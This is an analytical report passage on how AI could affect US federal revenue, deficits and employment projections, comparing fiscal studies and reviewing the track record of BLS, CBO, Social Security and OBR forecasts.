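To estimate the tax rate on AI's capital income, Dynan and colleagues start with CBO's estimate that new investments earning just enough to be worthwhile are taxed at about 10 percent on average. Profits above that level, and returns on assets that people already own, are taxed at about 28 percent, counting both corporate and capital gains taxes. They assume that half of AI's capital income falls into each group, which gives 19 percent, then lower that to 15 percent to allow for evasion.

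As an illustration, suppose that labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. This happens by 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. Treating national income as equal to GDP, and using 25.9 percent as the tax rate on the lost wages, revenue changes by:

15 × (0.15 − 0.259) = −1.6 percent of GDP

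The answer depends heavily on the two tax rates:

| Tax rate on capital income | Tax rate on lost wages | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (new investments that just pay for themselves) | 25.9% | −2.4% of GDP |
| 15% (mixture, after evasion) | 25.9% | −1.6% of GDP |
| 28% (existing assets and high profits) | 25.9% | +0.3% of GDP |
| 15% (mixture, after evasion) | 37% (top income tax rate) | −3.3% of GDP |

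A budget office would need to know how far the labor share falls, which workers AI replaces, and what kind of profit AI earns. A falling labor share might cost the Treasury almost nothing if most of AI's returns were unusually high profits that companies could not shelter from tax. If AI mainly replaced highly paid professionals, the revenue loss could be twice the central estimate.

As in the OBR's scenario, growth could make up for the loss, and here the economy would need to be about 10 percent larger. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US technology think tank, makes a related argument (ITIF 2026). Its simple model, which compares one year's revenue with the next, suggests that labor's share would have to fall sharply before revenue dropped at all.

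The formula supports this. With growth of 4 percent a year including inflation, and tax rates of 15 and 25.9 percent, the labor share would have to fall by about 6 points in a single year to stop revenue from rising. But rising revenue is a lenient test for a budget, because spending grows too and the deficit can widen even when revenue reaches a record high.

### Brookings, Yale and RAND

Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash studied a shorter period for Brookings. In their model, a once-in-a-generation productivity boom cuts the annual deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036. Fortune (2026) gives the saving as $2.2 trillion, which is consistent with the GDP of about $46 trillion that CBO's figures imply for that year. They then add five ways in which an AI boom might differ from earlier ones:

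- AI improves medicine, so people live longer and collect Social Security and Medicare for more years.
- Displaced workers claim income support.
- Income moves from labor to more lightly taxed capital.
- Interest rates rise.
- Competition with other countries over AI raises defense spending.

Together, these could cancel more than half of the saving. CBO's baseline deficit for 2036 is 6.7 percent of GDP, so a deficit of more than 4 percent would remain. Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios include neither the longer lifespans nor the higher defense spending.

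The Budget Lab at Yale University took its productivity assumption from a survey of economists and technologists. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the lab's economists entered productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade, into a small model of the whole economy. In 2035, debt reaches 118 percent of GDP without AI and 100.3 percent with the productivity surge and full employment. If many workers instead leave the labor force and receive $5,500 a year each, about the current level of unemployment benefits, debt reaches 108 percent. If the government pays them $42,000 a year each, close to the average value of retirement benefits, it reaches 112 percent.

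Job losses therefore remove about 8 of the 18 points gained from faster productivity growth, even with low benefits, while they have no fiscal cost in the third scenario of Dynan and colleagues. The difference arises mostly because Yale assumes that a smaller labor force reduces output and tax revenue, whereas Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the loss. Neither assumption is obviously wrong, but Yale's is easier to defend as a default because it does not require other workers to offset the loss exactly.

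In July, economists at Yale analyzed AI's effect on federal revenue alone. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that if GDP grew by 3.3 percent a year while labor's share of income fell, federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, so the extra revenue would cover about a tenth of it. With slow AI growth, revenue would barely change. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* adds that a shift toward capital income could roughly halve the revenue gain from rapid growth. John Iselin, who co-wrote the Yale analysis, told Axios that the government will miss out on a lot of revenue unless taxes on capital change.

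RAND, a nonprofit research organization, reached the most pessimistic results because its researchers started with job losses. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) considers a future in which AI replaces all human labor and a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. For each, the researchers varied whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell close to cost.

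If AI companies have monopolies, most of the lost wages become profits. Taxes on those profits would not replace the lost revenue without a large rate increase, since corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI is cheap, competition passes the gains to consumers as lower prices, and there may be little profit to tax. GDP measured in dollars could then shrink even if the country produced as much as before, but the government's debt would not. If prices fell by 5 percent and output stayed the same, debt of 100 percent of GDP would become about 105 percent. Dynan and colleagues do not include a case like this, because all the gains in their scenarios appear as someone's taxable income.

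In a November follow-up, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next fifteen years. The losses would fall most heavily on highly paid workers such as lawyers, analysts and software developers, who also pay a large share of income tax. Wenger attributes about two-thirds of federal revenue to taxes on labor. The August report's figure of 84 percent covers all individual income and payroll taxes, including income tax on dividends and capital gains, so two-thirds is probably the better measure of how much revenue depends on work. RAND also found that the shock to the budget would be comparable to a recession even if displaced workers later earned similar pay.

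| Study | Starting assumption | Measured in | Result if policy does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | TFP growth 0.5 or 1 point a year faster | 2056 | Debt 39 to 49 points of GDP below baseline |
| Brookings | Once-in-a-generation productivity boom | 2036 | Deficit about 5 points of GDP lower, but offsets could cancel more than half |
| Yale Budget Lab, reported by Axios | Productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for five years | 2035 | Debt 10 to 18 points of GDP below baseline, or 6 with generous new benefits |
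| RAND, in Price and Suresh | AI replaces 10 percent or all of human labor | During or after displacement | Corporate taxes do not make up for lost taxes on labor |

### Which assumptions an official body could defend

The studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In those that assume faster growth, the growth improves the budget but does not eliminate the deficit, and a shift of income toward capital makes the improvement smaller. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from a few inputs, and official bodies can justify the values they choose for some of these better than for others.

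Tax rates and benefit formulas are the easiest inputs. CBO already publishes effective tax rates for different kinds of investment, and Dynan and colleagues used them for part of their 15 percent rate. Their equal split between ordinary returns and high profits is a rougher guess, as is their reduction for tax evasion. An office could replace both guesses with estimates from tax records as AI companies' profits appear in them.

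An office could apply its existing rule for interest rates and also publish the result without that rule, as Dynan and colleagues did. No assumption about discretionary spending is neutral. Letting it grow only with inflation makes AI look better for the budget, while holding it at a constant share of GDP assumes that Congress will keep voting for increases. The office could defend either assumption as a convention if it used the same one every year.

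The evidence on AI's effect on jobs and the labor share is much weaker. An office could hold the labor share constant, as the OBR does in its baseline, and defend that with several decades of data. Those data come from before AI could do much professional work, so a constant share is a reasonable starting point for comparing scenarios, but it gives little reason to rule out a large fall.

The size of the productivity boost is the hardest input to defend and also the most important. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash found for Brookings that GDP growth had by far the largest effect on projected deficits. According to Reason, the technology boom that began in the late 1990s raised productivity growth by about 1 point a year above its long-run trend between 1995 and 2005. A budget office could base an "AI matches the internet" scenario on that figure, but it could not use the comparison to decide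 whether to put 0.1, 0.5 or 1 point in its baseline. In the model used by Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030 in the modest scenario, but growth reaches 15 percent a year when AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work.

CBO could let readers choose their own assumptions about AI. It already publishes a workbook in which anyone can change productivity growth, labor force growth, interest rates and inflation and see the effect on the budget. If CBO added the labor share and a tax rate on capital income, outsiders could test combinations of faster growth, job losses and a lower labor share without CBO endorsing any of them.

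## Whether AI's effect on jobs can be projected

The fiscal models need a figure for how many people AI puts out of work, and the economists who built them mostly assumed one. An official body that wanted to estimate it would probably start with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which projects employment in about 800 occupations and already adjusts some of them for AI. BLS has had modest success predicting which occupations will gain or lose jobs, but it has been much less accurate about the size of the changes. Its method also cannot show AI reducing the total number of jobs.

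### From population to occupations

BLS first projects the size of the labor force. It takes the Census Bureau's population projections by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and multiplies each group's population by the share it expects to be working or looking for work. It then projects total output, assuming full employment in the final year, and divides that output among about 300 industries. BLS has long used an input–output model for this division, which tracks what industries buy from one another. More hospital care, for example, means more demand for electricity and laundry services. Finally, BLS estimates how many workers each industry will need to produce its output.

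Finally, BLS projects a staffing pattern for each industry, meaning the share of its workers in each occupation. An occupation's total is then:

employment in the occupation = sum over all industries of (industry employment × occupation's share)

Suppose insurers employ 1 million people, of whom 10 percent are claims adjusters, and BLS expects the industry to grow to 1.03 million. With an unchanged staffing pattern, there would be 103,000 adjusters. If analysts think AI will let each adjuster handle more claims, they might lower the share to 9.2 percent:

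1,030,000 × 0.092 = about 95,000 adjusters

The number of adjusters would then fall by 5 percent instead of rising by 3 percent. But insurers would still employ 1.03 million people, so the shares of other occupations would have to rise. BLS can also lower its projection for a whole industry, but employment across industries must add up to a national total from the macroeconomic model, according to BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation*. Because that total assumes full employment, jobs that AI removes from one occupation reappear in others in the projections.

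### Adjusting for AI

When a technology is too new to show up in past data, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) research its likely effects and adjust their projections accordingly. For AI, they chose which occupations to research using published scores of how well the technology matches different jobs. They adjust a projection only where they find convincing evidence of a change, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

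Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* how BLS accounted for AI in its 2023–33 projections. BLS projected a 4.4 percent fall in the number of claims adjusters because insurers can photograph a damaged roof with a drone and have AI draft the payout estimate. AI also speeds up paralegals' document review, and BLS expected their number to grow by only 1.2 percent. Software development is well suited to AI too, yet BLS projected 17.9 percent growth in the number of developers, because cheaper software could increase demand and companies would need developers to build and maintain AI systems. Machovec and colleagues accepted that productivity gains might outweigh this demand but saw no clear evidence that they would.

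A year later, BLS published lower figures for several of the occupations it had linked to AI:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Projected change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | −5.1% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.5% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.7% | −4.9% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | +0.2% |
| All occupations | +4.0% | +3.1% |

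BLS does not seem to have become more pessimistic about AI, because it cut its projection for all occupations by more than it cut its projections for most of these occupations. The projection for customer service representatives went from 9.0 percentage points below the average to 8.6 points below it, and the one for paralegals barely changed relative to the average.

The August 2026 edition contains a larger revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3 percent from 2025 to 2035, down from 10.1 percent in the previous edition, although it raised its projection for all occupations to 3.5 percent. It did not explain the cut when it released the figures. It still expects the number of data scientists, who are part of the computer and mathematical group, to grow by 34.6 percent. It expects office and administrative support to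 lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, partly because of AI. It expects jobs in utilities to grow by 9.8 percent, twice the rate in the previous edition, and cites AI's demand for electricity as one reason.

### How past projections turned out

BLS's latest *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers 2014–24, found that 86 percent of the agency's projections were right about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. Most kinds of work grow in most decades, so predicting growth for every group would have done nearly as well. It would have been right for about 82 percent of them, because only four of the 22 major groups shrank.

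Comparing the projections with a simple rule is more informative. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes a rule that keeps each occupation's share of total employment fixed. BLS made this comparison for 2008–18, and again for 2012–22 in its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for that period.

| Period | Direction right | Average growth, projected | Average growth, actual | Detailed occupations where BLS was closer | Detailed occupations where the fixed-share rule was closer |
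|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 78% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 413 | 324 |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 432 | 316 |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 475 | 345 |

For 56 to 58 percent of occupations, projections by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) were closer than a rule that assumes no change in the mix of occupations. For 2014–24, BLS's errors in occupations' shares of employment added up to 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the rule. The rule's error equals the total change in the mix, so BLS anticipated only about 7 percent of that change. Some of the apparent change comes from statisticians reclassifying jobs, which BLS could not have projected, so its true performance was probably somewhat better.

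Errors in total employment were also large. BLS projected 149.1 million nonfarm wage and salary jobs for 2024, but there were 158.6 million. The projection was 6.0 percent too low, although extending the trend of the previous ten years would have produced an error of 13.0 percent. The shortfall of 9.4 million jobs is larger than the 5.9 million that BLS expects the whole economy to add by 2035. An error of that size could hide a loss of several million jobs to AI. According to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, BLS also skipped its evaluation of the 2014–24 labor force and macroeconomic projections, even though they determine the total.

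In a harder test, the Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) compared BLS's national projections with actual growth in 647 occupations across 36 states from 2014 to 2024. The average error was 28.2 percentage points, while the average occupation grew by only 8.3 percent. Extending each occupation's trend from the previous five years produced a larger average error of 34.7 points. The projections got the direction right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the trend. BLS does not design its national projections for individual states, so the test understates how well they work nationally. But the states' own projections were no more accurate, with an average error of 28.5 points.

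BLS also has trouble projecting trends that reverse. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt 2010) found that BLS had expected women's labor force participation rate to rise from 59.3 percent in 1996 to 61.4 percent in 2006. Instead, the rate peaked in 1999 and was 59.4 percent in 2006. The projected labor force was still only 1.7 percent too low, because the Census Bureau had underestimated immigration, which partly offset the error. A sudden change caused by AI would also break from past trends, and a second error might not offset the first.

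### Past predictions about technology

In the early 2000s, BLS expected digital cameras to reduce the need for people who developed film, even though employment data did not yet show a decline. It projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. The number actually fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. Machovec and colleagues present this as a case where research improved the projection, and BLS did get the direction right. But the occupation lost almost three times as many jobs as BLS had projected, even though the path of the technology was unusually clear because digital cameras were already replacing film.

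In the 2010s, by contrast, many people expected self-driving trucks to replace truck drivers, but BLS did not change its projections because it thought regulation and safety concerns would slow adoption. Employment of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023, so BLS was right not to project that the technology would replace them, though it underestimated how many drivers the economy would need. The Cleveland Fed found that driver employment grew faster than projected in every state it studied, exceeding even the state projections by more than 15 percentage points on average.

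A more famous estimate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who calculated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs machines might be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs, but readers treated the figure as a forecast. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) pointed to weak productivity growth as a sign that automation on this scale was not under way. Total employment rose from 147.7 million in 2013 to 170.0 million in 2024, according to BLS. Newer estimates of exposure to AI could also be mistaken for forecasts of job losses.

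### Exposure to AI is not job loss

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do, or help with, much of its work. Under one widely used measure, a task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Researchers then combine the task ratings into a score for the occupation.

Suppose a design firm has 40 designers who each spend 20 of their 40 weekly hours on first drafts, and AI halves that time. The same work now takes each designer 30 hours. If the firm gets no more orders, it needs only 30 designers. If it cuts its prices and orders rise by a third, it still needs 40, and if they rise by half, it needs 45. The designers are equally exposed to AI in all three cases. To project employment, an office would also have to estimate how much more customers buy when prices fall and whether firms adopt the tools.

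BLS began publishing AI exposure ratings alongside its projections in August 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how BLS combined five outside sources to sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Three estimate what AI could do in theory. The other two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Those records show the task but not who performed it, so a tenant who asks Claude to explain a lease could count toward lawyers' exposure. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 occupations are in the highest group, including web developers and customer service representatives. That is about a quarter of the 831 occupations BLS rated.

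BLS warns that the ratings do not predict job losses, wages or adoption. BLS also ranks occupations against each other within each source, so if AI became equally better at every kind of work, no occupation would change groups. The ratings can help a student compare two careers or an analyst choose which occupations to study, but a budget office could not use them to calculate how many people would be unemployed.

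### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveys avoid this problem because their questions are directly about employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 401 members of the public, as well as the economists, AI specialists and superforecasters, from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists also predicted which occupations would grow or shrink by 2030. A majority expected declines for general clerks and customer service clerks, according to *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, an article on the human resources news site HRD. BLS also expects declines in similar jobs.

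They were much less certain about total employment. In 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work. For 2030, assuming rapid AI progress, the 10th-to-90th percentile range ran from 54.7 to 62.3 percent. There are roughly 275 million Americans aged 16 and over, so that range spans about 21 million people, and 2030 is only halfway through a ten-year projection.

The forecasting platform Metaculus collects predictions continuously. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast is that US employment will be 1 percent higher in 2027 than in 2025, 0.5 percent lower in 2030 and 4 percent lower in 2035. BLS projects a rise of 3.5 percent by 2035. If both percentages applied to the 170.3 million jobs that BLS counts in 2025, the forecasts would differ by:

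170.3 million × (0.035 + 0.04) = about 12.8 million jobs

Metaculus uses the BLS figure as a rough guide to what would happen with little or no AI, and infers that AI accounts for most of the gap between that figure and its own forecast. This inference is only partly right, because BLS already includes some effects of AI on particular occupations, and its full-employment assumption would keep the total from falling much even if it expected AI to displace millions of people. The Metaculus forecast may also be biased, since anyone can take part and people who expect AI to be important may be more likely to join. Five professional forecasters also contribute and have to explain their reasoning. Metaculus has a good record on questions about shorter periods, but it acknowledges that these questions look further ahead than usual. Its forecast is better evidence that a large fall in employment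 is plausible than that the fall will be 4 percent.

### Whether a yearly cycle can keep up

AI can change a great deal between editions of the BLS projections. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. BLS published one set of projections during those thirteen months and will publish the next in 2027. The exposure ratings are more outdated, because the three theoretical sources consider only what AI could do by mid-2023.

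Some employment data also suggest that BLS has been too cautious. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to BLS survey data reported by the Daily Herald. BLS had projected a loss of 153,700 over the decade from 2024 to 2034. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive offices fell by 31,030 in the same year, slightly more than the 30,800 BLS had projected for the decade.

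These comparisons are suggestive but not conclusive, because they cover only one year. The survey leaves out self-employed people, whom the projections include, and Metaculus notes that BLS advises caution in using the survey to measure trends. Attributing the losses to AI is also as difficult here as it is with layoffs, because companies may have cut these jobs for other reasons. But if similar declines appeared in the next two years, the ten-year projections would be hard to defend.

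Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the main argument for a slower response in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organizations, which take time to change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A freelance project has a brief and a finished product to judge, while much office work has neither. Even at 41.3 percent, a client needs someone to identify the projects that the agent got wrong.

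Some evidence supports this view. Metaculus reports that only 15 percent of workers used AI daily in May 2026. In an earlier case, digital cameras made the main skill of photographic process workers nearly obsolete, yet a third of their jobs still existed ten years later. BLS makes the same argument for assuming that technology will progress at its historical pace.

Slow adoption is a good reason not to revise job projections every month, and BLS would gain little from doing so because its detailed counts of workers by occupation come out only once a year. But slow adoption is a weaker reason to expect small effects over ten years. If companies take five years to reorganize around a new tool, the tools of 2026 will have much of their effect by 2031, well before the current projections end in 2035. BLS could publish how quickly it expects employers to adopt AI in each occupation whose projection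 it adjusts. Readers could then compare that assumption with surveys of AI use every year, instead of waiting until 2035 to find out whether the job numbers were right.

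## How accurate official long-range projections have been

An AI series would borrow its methods from pension actuaries and budget offices, whose projections go back further than the occupational ones. These forecasters have usually done well with quantities that are fixed by law or change slowly with the population. They have repeatedly misjudged productivity growth, through which AI would have much of its effect on the budget.

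### Social Security after 2000

The Social Security Administration's actuaries have made long-range forecasts since 1942, but nobody published a full comparison of those forecasts with actual outcomes until Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*. They subtracted actual outcomes from the intermediate forecasts of life expectancy in the Trustees' reports of 1982 to 2010, and of the program's finances in the reports of 1978 to 2013. They also checked how often the outcome fell between the low-cost and high-cost assumptions.

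Until about 2000, the financial forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. After that, the errors grew, and almost all of them made the trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be. One reason is that Americans lived longer than the actuaries expected. The 2005 report projected that 65-year-old men in 2010 would live another 16.6 years on average, but the true figure was 17.9. Kashin and colleagues estimate that this error alone meant about 151,000 more men drawing benefits than projected. Only one of the 29 ranges the Trustees published for that life expectancy between 1982 and 2010 contained the outcome.

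The 2007–2009 recession might seem to explain this, because death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises. Earlier studies put the fall at about 0.5 percent for each percentage point of unemployment, which rose by 4.6 points:

4.6 × 0.5 = 2.3 percent

The errors in the 2010 report correspond to death rates 5.2 percent lower than expected for men and 7.6 percent lower for women, so the recession can explain less than half of either error. The errors also began several years before the recession.

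The actuaries did no better with births. The 2010 report overestimated that year's births by about 315,000, or 8 percent, and the Trustees were still lowering their fertility assumption in 2026. Their forecast of legal immigration in 2010 was off by less than 1 percent, largely because Congress sets the level.

Kashin and colleagues go too far in arguing that the actuaries' average forecasting error since 2000 is a lower bound on the uncertainty of their estimates for proposed reforms. In 42 percent of 110 such estimates, the effect of the reform was smaller than that error. But the error doesn't affect every estimate. If the actuaries underestimate the program's cost by 1 percent of payroll and Congress considers raising the payroll tax by 1 point, the increase would still bring in about 1 percent of payroll, so the error cancels out when the actuaries compare the funds with and without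 the reform. It would not cancel out for a reform that tied the retirement age to life expectancy. Many AI bills are like this second reform, because the cost of aid to displaced workers depends directly on how many workers AI displaces.

There is less material from the actuaries' side. According to the news article *Social Security's in worse shape than you thought*, the chief actuary, Stephen Goss, was unavailable to comment on the new research. He had defended the agency's methods in a 2013 note, after King and Soneji first argued that the agency underestimated life expectancy. Later events have helped the actuaries' case. US life expectancy barely rose between 2010 and 2019 and then fell sharply in the pandemic, so a forecaster who had extended the rapid gains of the 2000s would probably have overestimated it by a wide margin.

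The criticism that the Trustees did not check their own work is harder to answer. Mark Warshawsky, writing for the Mercatus Center, agreed that nobody had systematically evaluated the projections. He pointed out that most pension plans regularly compare results with projections and trace the differences to individual assumptions.

### CBO's errors grow with the horizon

CBO does evaluate itself. It removes the estimated effects of laws passed after each projection and then compares the rest with what happened. The usual measure is the average absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of direction. In *An Evaluation of CBO's Past Revenue Projections*, which covers projections made since 1982, CBO also calculated the errors of the administration's projections:

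| Year projected | CBO's average revenue error | Administration's average revenue error |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 1 year ahead | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 2 years ahead | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| 3 years ahead | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| 4 years ahead | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 years ahead | 9.9% | 11.5% |

The errors in CBO's projections level off after about four years, though CBO had too few longer projections to tell whether they stay level. Its five-year-ahead projections overestimated revenue by 5.6 percent on average, mainly because CBO rarely predicted recessions. The largest overestimate was 25 percent, in its January 2008 projection for 2009.

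CBO has tended to overestimate total spending as well, and the two errors partly cancel. In its 2019 evaluation, CBO found that its average miss on the deficit was 1 percent of GDP one year ahead and 2 percent five years ahead, with almost no bias. Debt is harder to project because each year's deficit error adds to it. The average miss on debt was 1.7 percent of GDP one year ahead and 7.1 percent five years ahead. A later evaluation (CBO 2024), which runs to 2023, found that the agency had tended to overestimate deficits and longer-term debt.

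The pandemic years made the record worse. In May 2022, CBO projected revenue for 2023 that was 11 percent too high and spending that was 9 percent too low, and it underestimated the deficit by 3.9 percent of GDP.

Private forecasters have not predicted the economy much better than CBO has. CBO compares its forecasts with the administration's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private-sector forecasts (CBO, 2023). When CBO's forecasts were far off, the other two tended to be wrong in similar ways, since all three faced the same surprises. This weakens the case for leaving AI projections to outsiders. Competing forecasts protect against mistakes peculiar to one office, but they would probably not have protected against an economic turn that no forecaster expected.

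In its 2025 review, CBO lists the main causes of errors in its economic forecasts since 1976. They include recessions, oil prices, the long fall in interest rates, changes in the trend of labor productivity, and the decline in labor's share of income. AI could affect the budget mainly through the last two.

### Wages are easier to project than profits

The totals hide large differences between taxes and programs. CBO (2026) gives its average errors for projections made about a year ahead:

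| Item | Average error | Actual amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security benefits | 1% | $1,575 billion |
| Payroll taxes | 3% | $1,748 billion |
| Medicare | 3% | $988 billion |
| Medicaid | 4% | $668 billion |
| Individual income taxes | 8% | $2,656 billion |
| Net interest | 11% | $970 billion |
| Corporate income taxes | 18% | $452 billion |

Social Security spending is predictable a year ahead because CBO knows the benefit formula and roughly how many people will collect. Payroll taxes are also fairly predictable because they follow total wages, which change slowly. Corporate taxes are harder to predict because they follow profits, which can fall by a third in a bad year, and so are individual income taxes, because they include tax on capital gains. For 2025, CBO's projection of individual income taxes was $163 billion too low, probably in part because the stock market rose much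 more than CBO had expected. The companies in the S&P 500 index were worth 30 percent more at the end of the fiscal year than when CBO prepared its forecast.

If AI moved income from wages to profits, it would therefore move revenue from a tax that CBO projects well to one that it projects badly. At the average errors above, CBO's projections would be off by about $52 billion for payroll taxes and $81 billion for corporate taxes, although corporate taxes raise only a quarter as much. Congress could end up with a less reliable budget even if a projection of AI's effects were right about the average change in revenue.

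Policy changes can also cause large errors. CBO's January 2025 baseline projected $76 billion in customs duties for that year, based on the tariffs then in force. The government collected $195 billion because the new administration raised tariffs. CBO counts the difference as a projection error because it adjusts for legislation but not for administrative actions, though better economic modeling would not have prevented it. Projections of AI's effects could miss in the same way if, for example, a president restricted the sale of advanced AI models.

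### The productivity surge of the 1990s

The closest precedent for AI is the spread of computers and the internet. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again after about 2005, and budget projections were wrong both times.

During the boom of the late 1990s, CBO underestimated revenue by nearly 10 percent, even in projections made one year ahead. Higher productivity was only part of the reason. Capital gains also surged along with share prices, and a growing share of income went to high earners, who pay the highest tax rates. An AI boom could easily bring all three.

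In January 2001, CBO projected budget surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits totaling about $6 trillion. Most of the difference came from new laws, including the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 and spending on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A current-law baseline deliberately leaves out such changes. But a substantial part came from the economy, through falling share prices, a recession that began within months and the 2008 financial crisis.

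According to CBO, revenue and spending errors in its five-year-ahead projections for 1989 to 2002 tended to push the deficit in the same direction, whereas those in its projections for 2009 to 2018 tended to offset each other. A budget office therefore cannot count on these errors canceling out during a technology boom.

Averaging over the past twenty-five years, as CBO now does for total factor productivity (TFP), helps to explain why projections are late. Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year, speeds up to 2 percent for a decade, and then returns to 1 percent. With a simple average, the office's trend five years into the boom would be:

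(20 × 1 + 5 × 2) ÷ 25 = 1.2 percent

That is much too low for the boom's remaining five years. When the boom ends and actual growth falls back to 1 percent, the average has reached 1.4 percent, and it stays there for another fifteen years. Giving more weight to recent years would make the office's projections reflect the boom sooner, but they would also overshoot by more when it ended.

Forecasters can instead use judgment to depart from the average, as CBO did when it added 0.1 percentage points a year for AI. Doing so could have helped them recognize the 1990s boom earlier, but it could also have led them to project an even larger surplus in 2001, when many economists believed the faster growth would last.

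### The OBR's productivity downgrades

The OBR has had the opposite problem. For most of the years since its founding in 2010, it expected British productivity growth to recover towards its rate before the financial crisis, and growth kept falling short. It cut its forecast by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year in November 2017, and by another 0.3 points in November 2025. Each time, it had treated weak growth as a temporary result of the latest shock, and it dropped that explanation only after several disappointing years. The second cut followed a summer review of the economy's productive capacity, which the OBR set out in Briefing paper No. 9, *Forecasting productivity*.

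The fiscal cost of the 2025 cut was large on its own. The OBR calculates that half a point less productivity growth adds about £40 billion to borrowing in 2030–31, so 0.3 points would add roughly:

40 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = £24 billion

Yet the OBR's forecast for borrowing in 2029–30, before counting new policies, was only £6 billion higher than in March. The OBR had also raised its forecasts for wages and inflation, and it expected more of the country's income to go to labor and consumption, which the government taxes more heavily. Forecast receipts were therefore £16 billion higher than in March, while forecast spending was £22 billion higher. The average revision to forecast borrowing that far ahead is £21 billion, so a major revision to the productivity forecast produced a smaller change in borrowing than usual.

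The September 2026 revision to Britain's productivity statistics raised past growth in output per hour to the same rate as the OBR's downgraded forecast, so some of the OBR's apparent overoptimism had been an error in the statistics. The revision doesn't explain all of it, because output per worker barely changed, but it shows that a projection's measured accuracy can depend on when someone checks it.

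Forecasts made closer to the year in question have not always been more accurate. In March 2024, the OBR expected the government to borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, but it borrowed £152 billion. The receipts forecast was almost exactly right, but spending was £64 billion higher than forecast, partly because a new government increased departmental budgets that autumn. The OBR's central pandemic scenario from 2020 had come closer because its errors offset each other.

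### How a small error compounds

A mistake about growth does more damage the longer it lasts, because each year's growth builds on the last. An economy that starts at 100 and grows at a constant rate reaches this size:

size after n years = 100 × (1 + growth rate)ⁿ

CBO expects growth of about 1.8 percent a year. The table compares this with slightly different rates:

| Growth per year | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
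|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 113.8 | 147.3 |
| 1.8% | 119.5 | 170.8 |
| 1.9% | 120.7 | 175.9 |
| 2.3% | 125.5 | 197.8 |

An extra half point of annual growth makes the economy 5 percent larger after ten years and 16 percent larger after thirty. Both effects are about five times that of CBO's 0.1-point adjustment for AI.

The effect on the debt ratio is bigger still. CBO projects debt of 175 percent of GDP in 2056. If growth were half a point slower and the debt in dollars did not change, the ratio would be:

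175 × 170.8 ÷ 147.3 = 203 percent of GDP

In reality the debt in dollars would rise too, because the smaller economy would produce less tax every year.

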